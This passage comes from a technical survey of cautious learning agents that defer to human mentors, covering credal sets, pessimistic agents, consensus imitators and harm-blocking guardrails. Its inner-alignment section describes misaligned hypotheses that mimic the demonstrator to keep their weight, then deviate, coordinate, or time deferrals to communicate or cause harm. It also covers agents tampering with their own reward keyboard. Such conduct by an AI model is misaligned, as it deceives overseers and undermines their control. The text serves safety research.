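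The exact relative-likelihood set would not have this fault. A network that recognised Soviet tanks by their shape would fit the training photographs just as well, so it would belong to the set at every α, and the interval for the American tank would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. But the exact set would be of little use, because large networks can memorise their training data. For almost any new picture and any label, some network fits all the training pictures perfectly and gives the new picture that label. A learner with the exact set would therefore defer on almost everything, much as it would under the unanimity rule.

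Practical sets are narrower because training finds only some of the networks that fit well. Architecture, initialisation and training therefore act as a prior by determining which of these networks are included. When Löhr and colleagues varied the constant they added at the start of training, the sets changed width even at the same α. With the largest constant, some sets for high α became wider than those for low α, probably because some networks never reached their targets. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the wrapper, whose width reflects only disagreement from random initialisation.

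So these methods remove the explicit prior, but their results still depend on an implicit one, which is harder to examine. With explicit weights, we can calculate that a decision stays the same unless the odds are wrong by more than a factor of 11. It is hard to tell how strongly a training procedure favours brightness over shape, or how much the procedure would have to change to reverse the decision.

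Guarantees that assume new cases come from the same source as the old ones don't help either. In Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm, the brightness and shape classifiers give the same answer on every photograph from the original two days. Pairing them therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the algorithm does not favor the pair, even though it would abstain on the American tank in the sun. Conformal calibration on the same photographs would produce a narrow set because the errors on them are small.

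Evidence from real networks is limited, because none of the experiments above deliberately made every network learn the same shortcut. The closest is *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), which trained classifiers on images of blood cells and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions. As the corruption got worse, accuracy fell significantly, but the sets from earlier credal methods barely widened. The networks' disagreement therefore gave little warning of their mistakes, though this doesn't prove that they all made the same ones. Larger models may be worse here. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites work by Kirsch showing that the supposedly independent members of a large ensemble can behave like far fewer models.

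The 2026 study by Löhr and colleagues proposes basing the width on how many similar training examples there are, instead of on disagreement. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training example then counts as up to one observation, depending on how close its embedding is to that of the new case. If these weights add up to e and give an estimated distribution p̂, the credal set contains every distribution p for which

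KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from p̂. When few training examples are nearby, e is small and the set is wide. On the corrupted blood-cell images, these sets grew substantially as accuracy fell.

The choice of α strongly affects how much evidence the learner needs. If all the nearby examples belong to one class, the lower probability of that class is α^(1/e), where e is the amount of evidence, measured in examples. At α = 0.95, which Löhr and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar images, the lower probability reaches 0.9 with evidence worth half an example. At α = 0.16, reaching 0.9 takes evidence worth more than 17 examples.

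Löhr and colleagues also constructed a medical example in which the training data are misleading. Of 120 patients with sepsis and unusual symptoms, the training data include only about 6. The data also include all the healthy patients from a subgroup with its own unusual presentation, so unusual patients in the training data are almost always healthy. Sending a patient with sepsis home incurs a loss of 20, while sending a healthy patient to intensive care incurs a loss of 8. Löhr and colleagues report that their method reduced the average loss in the worst outcomes and avoided catastrophic decisions.

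The method can work here because the patients with unusual sepsis differ measurably from the healthy ones, so they have few close neighbours in the training data. It would not help with the tanks if the network had learned to represent little except brightness. An American tank in the sun would then have an embedding close to those of the Soviet tanks, and the set would be narrow because many training examples would seem to support the wrong answer.

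## A reinforcement learner that plans for the worst plausible world

The classifiers in the previous sections answer one case at a time, and a wrong answer doesn't affect the next case. A reinforcement learner takes a series of actions to collect reward, and a single bad action can ruin everything that follows, so it can't safely find out which actions are that bad by trying them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that applies the worst-case rule to whole plans and can hand any decision to a mentor. The mentor may be a human or a policy that the designers know to be safe.

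The agent's hypotheses are *world-models*. Each gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, given the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior over a countable class of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, but they don't assume that situations recur or that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy under a world-model is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

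### The smallest set that covers most of the posterior

At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a set, starting with the highest, until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. If the weights are 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and β is 0.9, the set contains the first three models. The agent then follows the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. A policy's value under a mixture of models is never lower than its value under the worst of them, so this is the same as applying the worst-case rule to a credal set that contains every distribution over the selected models. The posterior weights affect only which models are selected, so the model with 10% of the weight matters as much as the one with 60%.

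The set contains only the most probable model when β is close to 0, and nearly every model that still has noticeable weight when β is close to 1. Like other plausible sets, it can shrink even when the data are noisy.

Suppose the learner in the running example used such a set. The models outside the set always have a total weight below 1 − β. The dissenting models have a total weight of 1%, so if 1 − β is 1% or less, at least one of them is in the set and the learner defers. If β is 0.95, the result depends on how the weight is divided. If one approving model has the entire 99%, it is the only model in the set and the learner acts. But if 198 approving models have 0.5% each and a single dissenter has 1%, the dissenter ranks first, so it is in the set and the learner defers.

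### When the agent asks the mentor

The agent also keeps a posterior over a countable class of policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it calculates

- X, the value of a mentor policy drawn at random from this posterior, in a world-model drawn at random from the posterior over worlds,
- Y, the pessimistic value, which is the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves over the set, and
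- Z, a positive random number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

The learner defers if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0. For example, if X is 0.7 and Y is 0.4, it defers when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time.

The comparison with X is meant to make the agent learn. A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so without this comparison it might never discover that the mentor's approach is better. Cohen and Hutter call the case Y = 0 the *zero condition*, in which every policy has a value of zero in at least one plausible world, so the agent has no action it can trust. They assume that true rewards always exceed some positive minimum, so the agent considers permanent zero reward possible but never receives it.

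Disagreement among the models therefore leads to deferral only indirectly, by lowering Y. If one course of action has a good enough value in every plausible world, the agent may take it without asking, however much the models disagree about the alternatives. This rule also has no explicit penalty for deferring, unlike the earlier examples.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

The safety result depends on the fact that Bayesian updating is unlikely ever to push the true model's posterior weight far below its prior weight. The probability that the posterior weight ever falls to d times the prior weight or lower is at most d.

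The coin that lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time, with equal prior weights, shows why. The learner's overall probability of heads is 0.7. After a head, the weight on the coin being fair falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.357. After a tail, it rises to 0.5 × 0.5/0.3, or about 0.833. The reciprocals of these weights are 2.8 and 1.2. If the coin is in fact fair, heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected reciprocal after the toss is 2, the same as before the toss.

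This holds in general. If an observation has true probability p and the learner's mixture of models gives it probability m, seeing it multiplies the reciprocal of the truth's weight by m/p. Averaging m/p over the observations with their true probabilities gives the sum of p × m/p, which is the sum of m, or 1. (If the truth rules out some observations that other models allow, the average is below 1, which only lowers the reciprocal's expected growth.) A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the gambler can't go into debt, they have at most one chance in c of ever multiplying their money by c, since a better chance would give them a profit on average. The truth therefore has at most one chance in 100 of ever losing 99% of its weight, since that would multiply the reciprocal by 100.

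The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long that is. It also holds for every policy, so the agent's choices can't invalidate it.

### Why the agent doesn't cause a disaster first

Let E be an event that depends on the history and the agent's next action, such as opening a valve while the pressure is too high. Consider a world-model that matches the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model and the true one assign the same probability to every observation, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.

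As long as the copy's weight is above 1 − β, the copy must be in the agent's set, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. If some other action has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses, so the agent doesn't cause E in either case.

This can fail only if the copy's weight falls to 1 − β or lower. Because the copy and the truth gain and lose weight together, the truth must then have fallen by the same proportion, and the martingale bound gives

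probability that the agent causes E first ≤ (1 − β) / (prior weight of the copy)

If the copy has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β must be 10^−8, so the agent's set must cover more than 99.999999% of the posterior. With β = 0.99, the formula gives an upper bound of 10,000 on the probability of failure, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

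The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter let the class contain every world-model that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and the theorem covers every event that a program can detect within similar limits. If the class contains all polynomial-time models, the theorem covers all events detectable in polynomial time. One value of β also protects against many events together, because the guarantee fails for all of them under the same condition, when the truth's weight falls by a large amount. With 1 − β = 10^−8, the agent has at most a 1% chance of being the first to cause *any* event whose copy starts with a weight of at least one in a million.

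The theorem applies to unprecedented events, whether good or bad, so an agent with a high enough β probably leaves the first cure for a disease to the mentor, just as it leaves the first explosion.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that might tamper with its own reward, though they stress that this argument is informal. One world-model predicts that the reward equals the number entered on a keyboard, and another predicts that it reflects how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the data as long as nobody interferes with the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent whose set includes both models would presumably expect little reward from doing so, because the second model predicts a low reward when the operators are unhappy.

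### How much still depends on the prior

Under the posterior rule, an agent that gave disaster a probability of one in a million would count it as a loss of at most a millionth of a unit of value and accept the risk for any larger gain. The pessimistic agent avoids the disaster whatever the gain, provided that the copy's weight stays above the cutoff. How far the weight exceeds the cutoff no longer matters, but the prior still determines whether it does. If another reasonable prior gave the copy a weight of one in a billion instead of one in a million, the bound at 1 − β = 10^−8 would rise from 0.01 to 10, and the guarantee would disappear.

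One in a million is also a generous figure, since under a simplicity prior it corresponds to a program of only 20 bits. If describing the true world takes 1,000 bits and describing the event takes another 20, a 1% chance of failure requires 1 − β to be about 10^−309. The designers can't check this requirement because they don't know the true world-model. Switching to a programming language in which the copy is ten bits longer multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

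Cohen and Hutter think the truth's small prior weight is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could make all the decisions for a long initial period, and the resulting posterior could then serve as the agent's prior. If this brought the truth's weight close to 1, a 1 − β of about 10^−8 would again be enough for the 20-bit event.

This helps only with models that the mentor's data can refute. The initial period can't change the weight of the copy relative to the truth unless the mentor causes E. The same is true of any other model that differs from the truth only about what the mentor avoids. If the prior gives such models a thousand times as much weight as the truth, watching the mentor can never raise the truth's weight above about one in a thousand. So the data can remove much of the dependence on the prior, but not the dangerous part, which concerns actions the mentor hasn't tried.

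### How well the agent does, and how often it asks

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring tends to zero.

A world-model whose predictions keep differing from the truth eventually loses its weight, so the models in the set come to agree with the truth about what happens under the agent's own behaviour. They may still be wrong about the mentor's policy, which the agent observes only when it defers. But while the mentor seems likely to do better, the agent keeps deferring with some positive probability, which gives it the evidence it needs to do as well as the mentor.

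The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which has a reward of 1, and "tails", which has a reward of 1/2. The mentor's average reward is 3/4. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. An observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% certain that they don't. Increasing β therefore makes the agent more cautious without making it simply imitate the mentor.

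This example also shows a gap in the safety theorem. The event "the observer becomes 99% certain" is simple enough for the theorem to cover if the class of models is rich enough. With β very close to 1, the agent then almost never takes the action that first makes the observer certain. The observer becomes certain anyway, so the mentor must usually take that action. The theorem restricts only who takes the last step, so an agent could still create a situation in which the mentor's normal behaviour triggers an accident, even if a mentor working alone would never have reached it. Designers who rely on the theorem need a mentor who is safe in the situations that the agent creates.

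Neither performance result bounds how many times the agent defers before the limit is reached, and a high β can make this number very large. Suppose the truth has 99.5% of the prior weight, and 400,000 other models share the rest equally. Each of the others predicts that the reward will drop to zero forever at a different step, whatever the agent does. With β = 0.99, the set contains only the truth. With 1 − β = 10^−8, it also contains all 400,000 alternatives, because the weight of each, 1.25 × 10^−8, exceeds 1 − β. The zero condition then holds at each of the 400,000 steps, and the agent defers every time. Each deferral refutes one model, as in the enumeration algorithm from the first section.

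Such a high β may also make the agent less useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. But the safety theorem may require the agent to ignore any pattern with even a one-in-100-million chance of being a coincidence.

Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. No one could build the agent as described, because computing the posterior over such a large class is intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of its properties.

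### Finite bounds for asking for help

Later researchers obtained finite bounds by making stronger assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that acts for T steps and whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. Its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

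They first show that asking for help isn't enough by itself. If the share of steps on which an agent asks tends to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret tends to 1, even with a mentor who is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the inputs into many sections and let the safe action in each be independent of the others, so the agent can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all million steps without one.

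Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class with finite VC dimension is simple enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places. Second, the problem must satisfy *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

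The algorithm maintains weights on the candidate policies, updates them with the mentor's answers and uses them to propose an action. If the mentor has previously chosen that action for an input close enough to the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check ensures that each mistake adds little risk. With inputs described by n numbers, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), so the *total* extra risk of catastrophe tends to zero as runs get longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks also tends to zero.

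*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to collect reward, in environments where some actions can't be undone. It measures regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and comparing the total reward each earns on its own path. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's performance result, which compares the two policies from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that had already made further reward impossible could satisfy that result, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there.

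Under similar assumptions, the expected regret and the expected number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both therefore shrink as a share of T, but very slowly when n is large. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Share of the first million steps on which the agent asks | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
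| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent must ask questions that cover the whole state space, though they suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number needed. They also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy for a Bayesian agent with a mentor. Its regret bound doesn't grow exponentially with the dimension, but it requires finitely many states and hypotheses. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers irreparable harm when there is no mentor and a cautious agent can only abstain.

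These algorithms need no prior over worlds, but they do need a distance measure under which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm, a suitable measure must place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent only has to calculate how far a new state is from those it has already asked about, but it must do so perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. The embedding-based credal sets in the previous section depend on distance in the same way.

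## An imitator that asks when plausible models disagree

The pessimistic agent in the previous section needs a model of the whole world because it judges plans by their results, whereas an agent that only copies its mentor needs just a model of the mentor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) design such an imitator, which has no reward to pursue, for environments that never reset. Like the pessimistic agent, it has a prior that it updates when it defers. This prior is over a class of policies that the mentor (the *demonstrator* in the paper) might be following, which can be stochastic and depend on everything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that the class includes the demonstrator's actual policy. This assumption gives them finite bounds, which the pessimistic agent lacked, on how much the imitator defers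 and how far it departs from the demonstrator.

### The lowest probability of each action

The imitator ranks the policies by posterior weight. A policy belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the policies ranked at or above it, itself included. Suppose the weights are 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. With α = 0.05, the set contains the first three policies. The fourth is excluded because the first four have a total weight of 99%, and 4% is less than 0.05 × 99% = 4.95%. With α = 0.01, all five belong. The set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth policy can't have more than 1/n of the total weight of the first n.

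For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it, and takes the action with that probability. It uses the remaining probability to defer, in which case the demonstrator chooses the action. With two plausible policies and two actions, this might give:

| | Action A | Action B | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
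| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The imitator's figures for A and B are lower probabilities in the sense of the first section, taken over the credal set of all mixtures of the plausible policies. The two figures can come from different policies, so they add up to less than 1 whenever the policies disagree. The imitator does not take payoffs into account, so it defers with the same probability whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous.

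If the plausible policies are all deterministic, the imitator follows the unanimity rule and acts only when they all choose the same action. If they are stochastic, it can defer more often than the disagreement between any two of them would suggest. Suppose there are three actions and three policies, and each policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two of the actions, with a different action left out by each policy. Any two policies overlap by half, but each action has probability zero under one of the three, so the imitator always defers.

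When the demonstrator's true policy is in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator is. Deferring can raise an action's total probability, because the demonstrator may then choose it. If the first policy in the table is the true one, action B has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, compared with 0.3 under the demonstrator. In general, if the imitator defers with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, so an action the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero.

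An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the posterior-weighted average instead of the minimum. If a policy with 1% of the posterior weight always takes some action and the other policies never do, the average gives that action a probability of 1%. A reinforcement learner penalised for departing from the imitator's policy could then take the action every time for a penalty of only ln 100, or about 4.6. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that such a penalty is unreliable when the trusted policy is a Bayesian imitator. They propose using the imitator that defers to replace the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

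### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α^−3 (24/w + 12)

The imitator may therefore defer infinitely often, but it must do so less and less frequently. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, although the imitator would defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop. The terms are cubed because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ. For an ordinary Bayesian predictor, which sees every outcome, Cohen and colleagues can bound the sum of squared disagreements, and the imitator's chance of seeing the choice adds a third factor of θ.

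They also prove that the true policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The set includes every policy with posterior weight at least α, so the true policy can drop out only if its weight falls from its starting value w to below α. By the martingale bound from the previous section, the probability of such a fall is at most α/w. While the true policy remains in the set, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's.

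This guarantee is vacuous unless α is below w. In the discussion of the result that followed Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Koen Holtman gave an example of what can go wrong. Ten billion policies start with equal weight and behave identically until some step, when all except the true one choose the same harmful action. With α = 10^−4, the plausible set can hold only 10,000 of them. The true policy is almost certainly missing, so the imitator takes the harmful action without asking. With α = 10^−11, the set contains every policy and the imitator defers.

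Keeping α below w makes the bound on deferral very large. To keep the chance of losing the true policy to at most 1%, the designers need α = w/100. The factor α^−3 is then a million times w^−3, and the 24/w in the brackets makes the bound grow roughly as 1/w^4. Halving w multiplies the bound by 16, and switching to a programming language in which the demonstrator's policy is ten bits longer multiplies it by about a trillion. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They also can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which the designers need to set α.

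The suggested remedy is the same as for the pessimistic agent, an initial period in which the demonstrator makes all the decisions. If half of the remaining weight is on policies that confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. But if rival policies disagree with the demonstrator one at a time, each at a different step, the true policy gains very little weight from each observation.

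A further theorem covers events that would have been unlikely over t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. It limits the probability that such an event happens with the imitator while the true policy is in the set. The theorem requires a *fair* environment and demonstrator, meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose earlier actions. If the demonstrator would never cause the event, the limit is zero, so the event can happen only if the true policy drops out of the set, which has an α/w chance.

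The theorem is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, the limit is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 10^−42,800. The bound on deferral holds only on average, so the proof has to allow for the event coinciding with an unusually long run of deferrals.

### The travel agency

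Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star. Each feature is "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client's tastes. With four features for each of three clients, there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own.

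With α = 10^−14, the imitator deferred 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation on only three steps in eight. On the other five, every policy does nothing, so the policies cannot disagree. The imitator therefore deferred on about 4% of the steps that needed a decision.

In one run, the imitator was cautious at step 1,000. The best-supported policy gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 22%, but other plausible policies gave it anywhere from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose it without asking only 11% of the time.

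The proven bound is enormous by comparison. If all the policies start with equal weight, which fits the posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues report, the bound on the sum of the cubed deferral probabilities is 2 × 10^50. An imitator could defer at every step for 2 × 10^50 steps and still satisfy it.

A rough calculation explains why it deferred so much less. A rival policy leaves the plausible set once its weight falls to about 10^−14 of the total, which takes about 46.5 bits of evidence. If the true probability of a feature is 1/3 and the rival's is 2/3, each answer from the demonstrator provides a third of a bit on average, so about 140 answers are enough. Three clients would therefore need about 420 answers. The actual number should be somewhat higher, because deferrals for each client stop only when the slowest of its features is settled.

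In this example, the number of deferrals grows with the logarithm of 1/α, and the same logarithmic growth appeared for density-ratio classes. Raising α to 10^−8 would reduce the estimate from 420 deferrals to 240, but it would raise the upper bound on the probability of losing the true policy from about 5 in a billion to 5 in a thousand. The agency is an easy case because the true policy was in the class by construction and no rival policy behaved like the demonstrator for a while and then changed.

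### Hypotheses with goals of their own

Policies that change in this way are central to the problem of *inner alignment*. A learner that searches a large class of hypotheses may select one that is itself an agent, pursuing goals that the learner's designers never intended. Such a hypothesis could predict the demonstrator accurately to keep its weight high, then make a harmful prediction when doing so served its goals.

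In his forum post, Cohen presented the imitator as a solution to this problem for idealised Bayesian learners. As long as the true policy is in the plausible set, a misaligned hypothesis can lower but not raise the probability that the imitator takes a given action without deferring. If the hypothesis deviates from the demonstrator, the imitator defers, and the demonstrator's answer counts against the hypothesis. Deferrals become rare but still happen when needed.

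In the discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how many deferrals this would take. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses support the same catastrophic action and only the true one doesn't. On each of the others, only a single false hypothesis doesn't support the right action. The split is N − 1 to one every time, so the learner can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to defer on all N. The number of deferrals must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought that w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a human demonstrator.

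Cohen agreed about the example but expected learning in practice to start much faster. Most wrong hypotheses predict people badly, so the first few observations would eliminate a large share of them. The remaining wrong hypotheses would be those able to predict the demonstrator but designed to deviate later. On this view, the prior weight of such hypotheses relative to the truth is what matters.

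Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for two actions and deterministic hypotheses. She assumed that the misaligned hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ, then adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that favour each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis favours the other action. Otherwise it defers.

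A lead of more than ε can't be due to the misaligned hypotheses alone, so removing them would leave the choice unchanged. When the learner defers, the two sides are nearly equal, so at first each answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. Once the total is down to about ε, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The number of deferrals is therefore roughly

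log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a billion, this is about 20 deferrals followed by about 1,000 more. The unanimity rule might need almost a billion. Kosoy's algorithm becomes the unanimity rule once the surviving weight falls below ε, because no lead can then exceed ε. The ε-contamination sets in the second section moved closer to the unanimity rule for the same reason. The algorithm also assumes that a weighted vote among the harmless hypotheses is safe, which Kosoy thought plausible but did not prove.

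### How large is the gap in prior weight?

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of deferrals for a deterministic human. For a stochastic human, where a misaligned hypothesis could slightly change the probabilities, he expected the number to be closer to (ε/δ)². But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, a misaligned model needs to be only 100 bits shorter, one part in ten billion, to have 2^100 times the weight. At one deferral a second, 2^100 deferrals would take about 4 × 10^22 years.

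Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a misaligned one. He reasoned that a misaligned model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate, so the part that predicts the demonstrator should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A misaligned agent might find a compressed description of a human this way. He added that if Cohen were right, designers could use the simplest model that fits the data and wouldn't need the consensus of many. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

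*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later answered six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one about deceptive hypotheses by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. According to an earlier version of that paper, most of these arguments describe a subroutine that hijacks the imitator. If Cohen and Hutter are right, even an imitator that never defers is probably safe in this respect, and a plausible set is an additional precaution. Someone who agrees with Christiano about the gap would instead worry that even the plausible set is impractical. Neither side in the 2021 discussion had a measurement of ε/δ.

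Kosoy came to accept that ordinary simplicity priors might favour misaligned hypotheses. A hypothesis has to specify where in the world the learner's data come from, which takes extra bits, but a simulated agent looking for learners to influence could work this out for itself. Kosoy proposed a prior that allows many bits for this part of the description without penalty, so that a misaligned hypothesis would gain nothing by shortening it. Christiano worried that the prior would have to be almost exactly right, because an agent inside a hypothesis could exploit any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought that most flaws would change the weights of the true and misaligned hypotheses by about the same factor.

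They also disagreed about when misaligned hypotheses would deviate. Cohen expected many of them to deviate at the same important moments, in which case one deferral would expose them all. Christiano pointed out that the learner is almost certain to ask when many hypotheses deviate at once, so competent hypotheses would spread out their deviations. Cohen replied that spreading out helps the group by using up the demonstrator's patience, but no single hypothesis gains from being caught first. Hubinger suspected that the hypotheses could coordinate anyway. If α is low enough, any deviation by a plausible hypothesis can cause a deferral, so this dispute affects only the number of deferrals. It would affect safety if the operators got tired of answering and raised α.

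### Consensus in practice

Christiano also doubted that anyone would run so many models. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, and he thought efficient learning algorithms would usually run only one hypothesis. Running all the plausible ones could multiply the computation by ε/δ. Kosoy suggested approximating the plausible set by training networks from different random starting points. Hubinger answered that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, and that larger ones probably do so even more. The same problem limited the neural network ensembles discussed earlier. Cohen agreed that ensembles may share errors and said he claimed to have solved only the idealised problem.

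Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, uses the name *consensus algorithm* for the general method of collecting, say, 100 hypotheses and acting only when they agree. Demski finds the argument for its safety attractive but thinks the assumptions are unrealistic. Cohen had said that realizability is reasonable for imitation because the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator. Demski objects that the list must contain a hypothesis that no rival ever beats, even by luck, and that this might require an exact copy of a person's brain. Even 100 neurons with ten settings each would give 10^100 candidates to run.

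Cohen and colleagues concede that any computational model will inevitably differ somewhat from the demonstrator. They suggest that the imitator might still be safe if the best approximation in its model class makes bad events unlikely, but they leave this to future research.

A limit on the number of deferrals also doesn't show when the last one will come. Two short programs can agree for longer than any computable function of their length and then differ. So designers can't keep the system in a safe training environment until it has finished asking, and Demski concludes that the system might need human help at any point in the future.

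Demski considers it decisive that misaligned hypotheses still influence when the system asks. A self-driving car might stop to ask just as it needed to swerve. A hypothesis could also time its disagreements to communicate with the outside world, or for when the human was likely to give a poor answer. Christiano had raised the related worry that many systems might stop and wait for humans at the same time. The theorem about rare events doesn't cover these cases, because it concerns only actions and observations, and fairness rules out any reaction to the asking itself.

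A misaligned hypothesis loses weight each time it causes a deferral. Suppose the demonstrator is certain to take some action and the hypothesis gives that action a probability of only 1/2. The imitator then defers half the time, and each deferral halves the weight of the hypothesis relative to the truth. With α = 10^−14, a hypothesis that starts with the same weight as the truth can cause about 47 deferrals before it drops out of the plausible set. That is a small burden on the demonstrator, but the harm Demski describes might take only one badly timed deferral. Lowering α makes the imitator less likely to take a harmful action by itself, but it also lets each misaligned hypothesis cause more deferrals.

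## A guardrail that trusts the most cautious plausible theory

A *guardrail* limits an agent less than the imitator in the previous section, which can do little except copy its demonstrator. The agent can propose any action, and the guardrail blocks only those that look too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that make a cautious estimate of the probability that an action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a cutoff C. Harm can be any yes-or-no event. Developers don't have to write a rule that defines it, but they do need a source of data that carries information about it, which the paper leaves to future work.

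The guardrail's hypotheses are *theories*, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every action. The guardrail starts with a prior over a countable set of theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues assume realizability. A cutoff of C = 0.1 matches the running example, where acting is worthwhile if the probability of safety is at least 0.9.

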